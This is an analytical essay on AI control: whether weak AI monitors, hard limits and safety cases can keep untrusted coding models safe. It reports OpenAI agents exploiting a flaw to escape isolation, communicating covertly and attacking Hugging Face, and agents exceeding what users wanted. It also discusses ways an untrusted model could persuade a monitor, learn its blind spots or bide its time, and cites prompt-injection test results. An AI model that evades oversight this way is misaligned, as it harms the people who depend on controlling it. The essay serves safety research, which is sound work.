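OpenAI's response in July shows that detecting a problem may not lead to a shutdown. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, fixed a security flaw the agents had used, and replaced the affected service on July 6, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart the next day. By July 8, according to METR, agents were communicating again, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI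 didn't know its agents were carrying out the attack.

These were tests of research and public models, so OpenAI may have had less reason to stop than with a product in use. After the attack it deactivated the main model involved and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, promised tighter safeguards for its research model. The shutdown supports the idea that detection can end a model's use, but the first detection had led only to repairs. Anyone who relies on a shutdown rule would have to show that the developer will recognise the first attempt and act on it, and measuring the monitor cannot show that.

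## Can a weaker monitor carry its share of the requirement?

Premise 5 of the argument is that developers can show the monitor meets whatever level the split assigns to it. When the other component is an untrusted model, the monitor must meet the full original level. In conventional systems, engineers meet such a requirement by making the checker far simpler than the thing it checks, so they can analyse nearly everything the checker might do. A small language model is weaker than the model it monitors, but that doesn't make it simple enough to analyse this way.

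### Why engineers keep the checker simple

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers who vouch for a critical component need to understand its behaviour almost completely. Complexity makes this harder and is also a source of faults. So engineers separate the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the useful work, and keep the protective parts as small as they can.

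Lui Sha applied this idea to control software in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw's (2008) doctoral dissertation, from Sha's university, explains that the resulting Simplex architecture keeps the safety of one subsystem while gaining the features of another. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the paper, Sha's main finding was that reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core than on the differences between components that N-version programming relies on.

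*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system:

1. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. It may be complex, and it comes with no guarantees.
2. A high-assurance controller can keep the system safe, perhaps slowly or clumsily.
3. A decision module watches the system and the proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller when it detects an unsafe one.

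A doer/checker design is similar, but the checker may simply block the action or shut the system down. In both designs, the complex part can propose any action but can't act without permission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority.

The checker only has to decide whether the system could still recover after an action, not whether the action is the best one or even a good one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres, so the checker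 must brake before the gap gets smaller than that.

That rule is a single inequality, and an engineer can prove that it works for every speed and distance in the model. The proof doesn't depend on who or what is driving, so it stays valid when somebody replaces the main controller.

The backup doesn't always have to be simple too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks while the system runs can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions among F-16 fighter jets, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

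### A monitor that saves pilots

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

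The US Air Force, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the number as 13.

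The system works well because its job is narrow. Engineers can describe the danger in terms of the aircraft's motion and the ground below, and one standard manoeuvre usually avoids it. The system doesn't need to understand what the pilot is trying to do.

Even so, the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, which leaves 2%. This miss rate is acceptable partly because pilots rarely fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a monitor adds to confidence in the main controller but doesn't replace it, and there is no such confidence in an untrusted model.

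### A weak model is not a simple one

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety monitors, explains that a monitor can be highly reliable because it is simple. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule "the robot must not collide with a human" by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser. But only machine learning can reliably find pedestrians in a camera image. A conventional check on the raw image may be too cautious to use, or engineers may not manage to write one at all.

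The trusted monitor is in the second situation because it has to be a trained model, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding of trained models infeasible. A small language model with four billion weights is less capable than a model with several hundred billion, but tracing why it approves one command and blocks another isn't much easier.

A small language model has a much broader job than the F-16's monitor, and nobody understands it nearly as well as engineers understand that monitor.

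Bloomfield and Rushby don't rule out AI monitors. They suggest layers of protection, in which a simpler monitor checks the AI monitor and the last layer is conventional software. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues came to a similar view in an earlier project on self-driving cars. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), they recommend monitors as a way to place less trust in machine learning, but say engineers should not assume that failures are independent and should use experimental data where possible.

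### A better driver and a less effective monitor

If nobody can analyse a monitor, a developer could measure it instead. They could estimate how often the main component creates a dangerous situation, estimate the monitor's coverage separately, and multiply the first estimate by one minus the coverage. This takes far less testing than waiting for both to fail together. The coverage figure would also seem to stay valid when the main component changes.

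Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory", because a monitor's coverage depends on the kinds of dangerous situation the main component creates. They tested this in simulation on a car driven by a neural network, saving a copy of the network at five stages of its training. The monitor was conventional software that stayed the same throughout. It tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to one.

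Terrosi and colleagues combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network drove every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented each crash, while keeping early false alarms from changing the course of the trip.

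The table gives results for the default traffic and for twice as many vehicles. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Training stage | Default: crashes alone | Default: coverage | Default: crashes with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes alone | Twice the vehicles: coverage | Twice the vehicles: crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
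| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In default traffic, the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57 as the driver improved. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the driver crashed 26% less often than the second when it drove alone, but 18% more often when the monitor was on. At those rates, the second version would crash 69 times alone over 100 kilometres, and the monitor would prevent about 52 of those crashes, leaving 17. The fifth version would crash 51 times alone, and the monitor would prevent about 31, leaving 20.

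Training seems to have removed many crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, which lowers coverage but doesn't make the car less safe. But the remaining crashes rose from 17 to 20, so the fifth version also seems to have caused new ones that the monitor handled badly.

The second effect is less certain than the first. Each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the fall from 0.76 to 0.57, but not of the 18% increase on its own. However, the fifth version with the monitor also did worse than the second version at the other three traffic levels, by 4% to 14%.

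The fifth version and its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over all four levels. A developer who measured coverage on the second version and assumed it hadn't changed would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists, not as evidence of how common it is. Their car crashed about once per kilometre at the start, and they don't expect the numbers to apply to real vehicles. Their monitor also couldn't cause an accident, whereas a real one might cause one by braking hard in front of another car. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a better-trained driver or with language models.

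The result is consistent with the claim that engineers needn't verify a checker again when the main controller changes, because that claim is about a checker proven to catch every unsafe action. It doesn't matter which unsafe actions the controller attempts if the checker catches them all. But when a checker misses some kinds more than others, the share of unsafe actions it catches depends on how often the controller attempts each kind.

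An AI monitor will always miss some kinds of dangerous output more than others, so its coverage can change when a company replaces its model, which happens every few months. Suppose an untrusted model produces 80 obvious and 20 subtle dangerous outputs in a million tasks, and the monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Its coverage is 82%, and 18 outputs get through. The next version produces only 10 obvious ones and the same 20 subtle ones. Coverage drops to about 52%, and between 14 and 15 get through. The new version is safer, but a developer who still assumed 82% coverage would expect only five or six to get through.

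Similar doubts have come up about AI judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well specially trained judges continue to work as the models they judge change. Terrosi and colleagues advise assessing the main component and the monitor together after every change to the main component, which they admit is much more work.

### How much testing a claim takes

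Suppose a monitor misses a share p of dangerous outputs. The chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, developers need a test that a monitor with a miss rate of p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

To support a claimed miss rate of 1%, developers therefore need to test the monitor on about 300 dangerous outputs without a single miss. A claim of 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the monitor misses one output, the 1% claim requires about 470 instead of 300. If the developers then retrain the monitor to fix the mistake, they have a new monitor and must restart the test with new examples.

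Testing quickly becomes impractical as requirements get stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. To support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for about 115,000 years without failing.

Aircraft get certified anyway because engineers know a lot about them before testing begins. If the engineers are 95% confident that their methods left no dangerous faults, then n hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also be free of failures. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this tenfold extrapolation applies to AI components, because it depends on a kind of understanding that nobody has of trained models. An AI monitor therefore needs more testing than a simple one to support the same claim.

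The arithmetic also holds only if the test cases are representative, with the same mix of dangerous outputs that the monitor will face in use. If an untrusted model produces something dangerous on one task in ten thousand, collecting 3,000 real examples takes 30 million tasks. Somebody also has to recognise the examples, including those the monitor would miss. If the developers look only at what the monitor flags, they will measure a miss rate of zero. They could have people read all 30 million outputs instead, but a company that can do that has little need for a monitor.

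Developers can use substitutes, such as mistakes written by people, mistakes collected from an older model, or outputs from a model instructed to misbehave. These are much easier to obtain, but none is certain to have the right mix of mistakes. The driving experiment shows how misleading an older version's mistakes can be. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues ask engineers who rely on simulations to justify the purpose of each simulation and establish confidence in it. Planted mistakes need the same justification.

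Ferreira and colleagues add that a monitor's effectiveness may vary between threats, so testers should include every threat that a safety analysis identifies. With 20 kinds of dangerous output and a claim of 1% for each, the test needs 6,000 examples instead of 300.

### Using the monitor to save on checking by people

Having people check outputs accounts for most of the cost, so a developer might hope that an AI judge could do most of the checking. Judges have biases, such as favouring their own answers, but researchers can correct for these. They average the judge's scores over many outputs, have people check a small sample, and adjust the average by the judge's error on that sample.

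Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human-checked outputs by more than half. With unlimited scores from the judge, the human-checked sample can at best shrink to 1 − ρ² of its original size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed one half. In their experiments on two standard tests, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

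In a safety test, a model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are safe. If an untrusted model is safe on 99.9% of tasks, a judge that is right about 99.8% of outputs is less accurate than the model. The limit therefore applies to nearly any monitor of a model that is rarely unsafe.

But this limit applies to measuring, and a monitor subject to it can still be excellent at blocking. Suppose the judge catches every dangerous output and raises only two false alarms per thousand outputs. Used as a monitor, it would block everything dangerous, but it would reduce the human-checked sample by only about a third, because most of what it flags is harmless.

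Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can be highly accurate and still seriously biased. If 1% of a model's outputs are dangerous, a judge that calls every output safe is right 99% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones.

### How well weak models judge strong ones

Research on scalable oversight, which asks how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones, has tested weak judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and a judge decided which statement was true before reading the debate and again afterward.

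Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model of the kind a company might use as a cheap monitor, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Neither of the other two small models improved.

A monitor usually gets only the untrusted model's account. In the study's closest condition, a single strong model argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the judge could question it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 84.4% for its first opinion to 76.6% after the exchange. This is some reason to show a monitor what the untrusted model did but not its explanation of why. The evidence is indirect, because the judges had to assess claims about facts, whereas a monitor can inspect the code itself.

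Larger differences in ability seem to make oversight harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research on four games, including one about hidden backdoors in code. Oversight succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

It is less clear that the difference in ability is the cause. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studied how models in training learn to win a judge's approval without giving better answers. This can happen because judges score how plausible an answer looks. Judges of the same size from different families varied widely in how well they resisted this. Most of the experiments used judges at least as large as the models they judged, so the results offer little direct evidence about weak monitors. But they suggest that developers can't infer a monitor's miss rate from the sizes of the two models.

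Some evidence supports using weaker models as judges. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges chosen from the strongest models of one half-year to compare the answers of models released in the next. Their comparisons predicted the newer models' abilities fairly well, and the choice among the top three judges made little difference.

A monitor has a harder task than these judges. It must judge whether a single output is safe, which is more like scoring answers one at a time, and the study's predictions were considerably worse when judges did that. A judge's mistakes also partly cancel out over the many comparisons it makes to rank two models, whereas a monitor's correct verdict on one command can't undo the harm from another that it missed.

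### Checkers without AI

A checker can be less capable than the thing it checks. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous search, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication.

Engineers can design systems to take advantage of this. A self-driving car's main controller can submit each action with evidence that it is safe, so the monitor only has to verify the evidence. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a self-driving car monitor that belongs to a small trusted base, on which the safety of the whole car depends.

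An untrusted coding model could also be required to supply a mathematical proof that its change meets a specification, and a small conventional program could check the proof. This would work even against a hostile model, because an invalid proof would fail the check. The hard part is writing a specification that rules out everything dangerous.

Ordinary software can also limit harm without judging the model's work. Suppose a company's payment system refuses any payment over £100 and any that would bring the day's total above £1,000. The model then can't lose the company more than £1,000 a day through payments, however capable or hostile it is, and nobody needs to know any monitor's miss rate. Similarly, a program could let the model delete data only if a recent backup exists that the model can't reach. Like the check on the car approaching the wall, the program only has to decide whether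 the company could recover from the action, not whether the action is wise.

There is some evidence that checks at the point where an agent's action takes effect can compete with an AI judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that such checks did significantly better than a small AI judge, and that even the strongest judge it compared, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not significantly better than the checks. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the written policy to apply made it worse, because it became too strict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also argues for fixed, rule-based safeguards around AI agents, but its evidence is weaker because it used models from only one family and a model had labelled 39 of its 54 code-quality cases.

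A limit works only if the model can't get around it. OpenAI's agents, for example, got around their isolation in July 2026. Designers can also undermine a checker by letting the main component override it when that component judges an action safe, which makes the main component's judgement critical to safety again.

Simple rules also block some legitimate work. A car that keeps a wide gap from every obstacle may be unable to enter a narrow alley, and a £100 limit blocks a genuine £150 invoice. Engineers can add exceptions, but each one complicates the checker, which is the part that needs the strongest evidence that it works.

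Where such limits work, they can reduce what the AI monitor has to achieve, because how strict a requirement is depends partly on how severe the harm could be. A mistake that costs at most £1,000 requires a much weaker safety claim than one that could destroy a company's records, and a few hundred good test cases might be enough to support the weaker claim.

But ordinary software can't limit every kind of harm. Once the model has sent a customer's medical history to a stranger, the company can't undo that the way it can restore a deleted file. A flaw that lets attackers into a program may be a single plausible line in a change the model had permission to make, and rules about permissions or file sizes won't catch it. Someone has to read and understand the line, and because these models write so much code so quickly, the reader will usually be another AI model.

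## What would a sound safety argument for such a pair need?

When only another AI model can read the code fast enough, developers need an argument that the pair is still safe enough to use. Engineers present such an argument and its evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that a safety case covers one application in one operating environment and that engineers maintain it throughout the system's life. Industries that use safety cases now include healthcare, high-rise building and AI.

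### Safety cases for advanced AI

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. Developers first describe the whole system and the setting they plan to use it in. They list the outcomes they consider unacceptable and justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. They then divide the system into parts and assess how these could cause an unacceptable outcome, alone or together. One example of a part is a language-model agent combined with a classifier that monitors its outputs, which closely resembles an untrusted model and its monitor.

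Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that measures around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument for an untrusted model with a monitor relies on the measures around the model. Here, Clymer and colleagues recommend assuming that some models use their best strategy for getting past those measures, so the monitor's average miss rate isn't enough.

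In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) criticise relying on AI advisers, which they describe as AI guarding AI. They expect both systems to fail in the same way unless the adviser is a different model with different training data. The objection also applies to a monitor, although a monitor has a narrower job than an adviser because it judges one output at a time.

McDermid and colleagues also sketch a safety case that puts evidence about an AI model in one module and evidence about the system around it in another. Tests of the untrusted model and of the monitor would each belong in a module about that model. Evidence that the two are independent belongs in the system module, because independence is a property of the pair and testing either model alone cannot establish it.

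Most of the available evidence comes from watching how models behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts published evidence by type and lists many more sources for behavioural tests than for explanations of how a model works inside.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a safety case has to support two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. They think adding a different second component probably makes a system much safer but increases confidence less, because nobody can say how much it helps in a particular case. A monitor could therefore improve safety a lot even if its developers can't prove much about how safe the system is.

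Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that people writing a safety case list every doubt they can think of, then either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. An obvious doubt about a coding model and its monitor is whether the monitor does as well on the model's real errors as it did in testing.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants its monitor to miss a harmful change from a coding model at most once in 100,000 tasks. At a million tasks a month, that still allows ten misses a month, so the target is only suitable for harm the company can recover from.

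In testing, the model makes a harmful change in one of every thousand tasks, and the monitor misses 1% of the harmful changes that testers planted in ordinary code. A developer who assumed these failures were independent would multiply the two rates, get one in 100,000, and conclude that the pair just meets the target.

The company then collects harmful changes the model actually made and finds that the monitor misses 30% of them. The result is now 0.001 × 0.3, or 30 in 100,000, although neither model has changed.

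Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this gap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the other model's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example the ratio is 30, so the pair lets through 30 times as many harmful changes as the multiplication suggested.

The monitor may have done worse on the real errors because the two models share blind spots, or because the planted errors were too easy. The company could test an unrelated monitor on both sets of errors. If that monitor also missed the real ones about 30 times as often, easy test cases would be the likelier explanation. In either case, the safety case has to use the 30% miss rate on real errors.

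These numbers are invented, but a smaller gap of this kind has appeared in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run with an AI monitor that checks many of its actions before they take effect. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure Ghanem's ratio. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

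So far the company has relied on the coding model's low rate of harmful changes. If nobody accepts claims about how an untrusted model behaves, the company can't use that rate and has to allow for a harmful change in every task.

| Tasks with a harmful change | Share the monitor misses | Harmful changes that get through per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 30 |
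| All | 30% | 30,000 |
| All | 0.001% | 1 |

Nobody expects a coding model to do harm in every task. But any lower figure is a claim about the untrusted model.

Without such a claim, meeting the target requires a monitor that misses at most one in 100,000 harmful changes. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 representative harmful changes with no misses, by the rule of three (three divided by the miss rate). If one task in a thousand produces a harmful change, collecting that many real ones takes about 300 million tasks.

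The company could test the pair as a whole instead. If no harmful change got through in about 300,000 ordinary tasks, that would support the same target. This takes a thousandth as many tasks, because the coding model's low rate of harmful changes counts toward the result. The result therefore covers accidents, but not a model that behaves well during the test and badly later. People would also have to check all 300,000 tasks for harmful changes that the monitor had passed, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes per task.

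### What the two models share

A dependent failure analysis for this pair would list everything that could make both models fail together. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems in a software project can share and gives a way to test for each. The table below extends that list and adapts it to the coding example.

| Shared element | How it could defeat the pair | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
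| Training data | Both models learned the same insecure habit, or the same planted trigger, from the web | Train the monitor on different data, including corrected examples of the coding model's real errors | Disclosure of how far the training data overlap; harmless markers planted in public text, to see whether both models pick them up |
| Base model | Both models have the same gaps in knowledge | Build the monitor from a different base model, and don't train it on the coding model's outputs | Records of each model's origins; comparison with an unrelated monitor on the same errors |
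| Developer | The same rewards taught both models to accept any code that passes its tests | Use different rewards and a separate team for the monitor | Tests by an outside group; checks that the monitor judges a change the same way when it can't tell who wrote it |
| Specification | Neither model's rules cover making a private folder public | Derive the monitor's instructions from an analysis of what could go wrong | Review by the people who own the requirement; planted changes that do harm without breaking a written rule |
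| Inputs | Both models believe a false statement that a backup exists | Get such facts directly from the systems concerned | Tests with false statements and planted instructions |
| Infrastructure | An outage stops the monitor, and changes take effect unchecked | Block every change that the monitor hasn't approved | Drills in which engineers switch the monitor off; a log of which model version made each check |
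| Communication paths | The coding model persuades the monitor, or learns from its verdicts what gets through | Start a fresh monitor for each check, and send back as little as possible | Attempts by testers to pass messages; an audit of what each model can read and change |

The infrastructure row is the easiest to deal with, because engineers can switch the monitor off and watch what happens. Training data are much harder, because testers can look for a particular bad habit, but no test can rule out one that nobody has thought of.

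### Making the monitor different

Using another company's model can reduce what the pair shares, but models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) addresses the closely related question of how often two checks miss the same dangerous action. Yang tested four AI judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 560 actions that a good check should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairs of judges from different companies did little or no better than pairs from the same company.

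If a second AI monitor halved the misses in the coding example, as it did for Yang's two judges, about 15 harmful changes per 100,000 tasks would still get through. Adding more monitors soon stops helping if they share weaknesses.

Giving the monitor different information may be more useful than using a monitor from a different developer. Anthropic shows its monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the content of any files or web pages the agent has read. This stops the agent from talking the monitor into a bad decision. The monitor also performed worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes when Anthropic left this material in. Without it, though, the monitor can't always tell whether the agent looked something up, such as the name of a job, or made it up.

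Removing information isn't enough, though. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the monitor with artificial examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Removing information and adding these facts both fit the principle that the monitor should get its facts from the source, not from the model it is checking.

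Repeated attempts can undo some of this benefit. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps false alarms from ruining a long task, and an agent that made a mistake will usually choose a safer route. But if a model kept attempting the same kind of harm, and each attempt had an independent 30% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 66% of the time. A safety case therefore has to count misses per task rather than per attempt.

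### Adding hard limits

Ordinary software fails differently from a language model. In Yang's tests, the text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the language-model judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, very close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

This is encouraging, but Yang doesn't claim that the two are independent, because there were too few data to establish it. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in areas they weren't written for, such as cloud services. On another research team's collection, every check missed most cases, and pairs of a rule set and a judge were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

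In the coding example, 30 harmful changes get through per 100,000 tasks. Adding rules whose misses are independent of the monitor's would reduce that to about 4 if the rules missed 13.4% of harmful changes, or about 16 if they missed 52.9%, but neither number meets the target.

Yang's rules match dangerous patterns in the text of an action, so a model that knew the patterns could word its actions to avoid them. Limits on permissions don't have this weakness, because they apply however the model words its command. Anthropic also has "hard deny" rules for actions, such as leaking data, that its monitor should never approve. These are weaker than limits on permissions if the monitor still has to recognise the action.

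Strict limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes running an agent in an isolated environment as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A company will therefore probably reserve strict limits for the few actions that could do the most damage and rely on the monitor for the rest.

### Testing the pair after every update

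Ghanem wants developers to measure the ratio again whenever either model changes. The monitor's coverage can shift when the coding model improves, and a new version of the monitor can be worse than the old one. When Yang used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, it missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, although Yang collected its answers under somewhat different conditions.

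Developers may not know that a model has changed. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of questions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the field that records which model replied, and without it Yang would have attributed the older version's results to the one requested.

Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Yang added rules about cloud services to the rule set, which reduced the number of actions the rules missed by a fifth. But the AI judges had already caught the additional actions, so the rules and judges together caught no more than before. A developer who looked only at the rules' score would have reported a safety improvement that didn't exist.

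Joint testing takes a lot of work. If the company needed 300,000 checked tasks to support its target, it would need that many again after each update. A practical compromise would be to give each new version few permissions at first and add more as evidence accumulates.

### Allowing for shared problems that tests can't reveal

Even a perfect test result depends on what the testers consider harmful, and they may overlook the same kinds of harm as the two models. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and that investigators traced the failures to the requirements themselves.

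A sound safety case should therefore include a separate term for shared problems, as Littlewood and Rushby do for pairs of reactor protection systems. The 30% miss rate already includes every shared weakness that showed up in testing, so this term covers only what the tests couldn't reveal.

British guidance for nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability of common-cause failure no lower than one in 100,000. In the coding example, that figure alone uses up the whole target, leaving no allowance for ordinary mistakes by either model. The company could set a looser target, such as one in 10,000, and use hard limits to keep the harm from each failure small enough to justify it.

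### Having people review samples

People can check a random sample of the changes that the monitor approved. This takes much less work than reading everything, but it can show that a pair is unsafe more easily than it can show that a pair is safe. If 30 harmful changes per 100,000 tasks were getting through, a sample of 10,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding none would be encouraging, but showing that the pair met its target would take a sample 30 times as large.

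The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise harm. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's commands. The experimenters once replaced a command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the AI monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had seen at least 50 requests rejected it about 5% of the time.

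Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because the code wasn't their own. They were also clicking through a stream of requests, which is very different from studying a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the reviewers' performance too. Ghanem suggests planting known errors in the material reviewers read and having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

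The safety case also has to specify what happens to outputs that a monitor sends to a person for review. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if sending an action for review counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is valid only if someone competent reads what the judge sends.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Some safety engineers think developers should stop trying to prove that AI models are safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that a system can be safe even if the AI inside it isn't, as long as a separate, simpler safety function can step in. If the AI behaves badly, that function may step in too often, but this makes the system unreliable rather than unsafe. Designers can then use the most capable AI available and even let it keep learning.

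If a system has no separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen require three claims: that the monitor will detect trouble in time, that the fallback can keep the system safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail. For the coding model, the fallback is to leave the code unchanged. This is usually safe, but not if the change was an urgent fix for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

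Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this view to language models in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They consider it intractable to align a model whose workings nobody understands. Training can suppress harmful outputs, but they expect it to remain imperfect because there are huge numbers of possible defects, each rare. They would put the effort into checks outside the model. They accept that the checker will often have to be an AI too, and call for research on checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

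The best argument for external checks is that a good one doesn't depend on understanding the model. A permission limit will work as well as before even if a company replaces the coding model or discovers that it has been behaving badly for months. Good behaviour in testing can't give the same assurance, because the model might behave differently later.

The opposing view is that much of the safety has to come from the model itself. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on external measures at first, and increasingly on the model's own trustworthiness as AI becomes more powerful. The coding example shows why. If the safety argument assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, the monitor must miss no more than one harmful change in 100,000, and probably nobody could demonstrate that. If better training made harmful changes ten times rarer, a monitor that still missed 30% of them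 would let through 3 per 100,000 tasks instead of 30.

A test of resistance to planted instructions also supports this view. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models without a monitor, they succeeded 0.09% of the time. So the choice of model mattered far more than whether there was a monitor. But Anthropic paid for the test, and the attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model. The attacks also came from outsiders, so the result is only weak evidence about a model with harmful aims of its own.

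Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of relying on the model. Rare inputs that no test includes may cause failures, and a model may behave well only while it waits for a chance to do harm. They think ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances.

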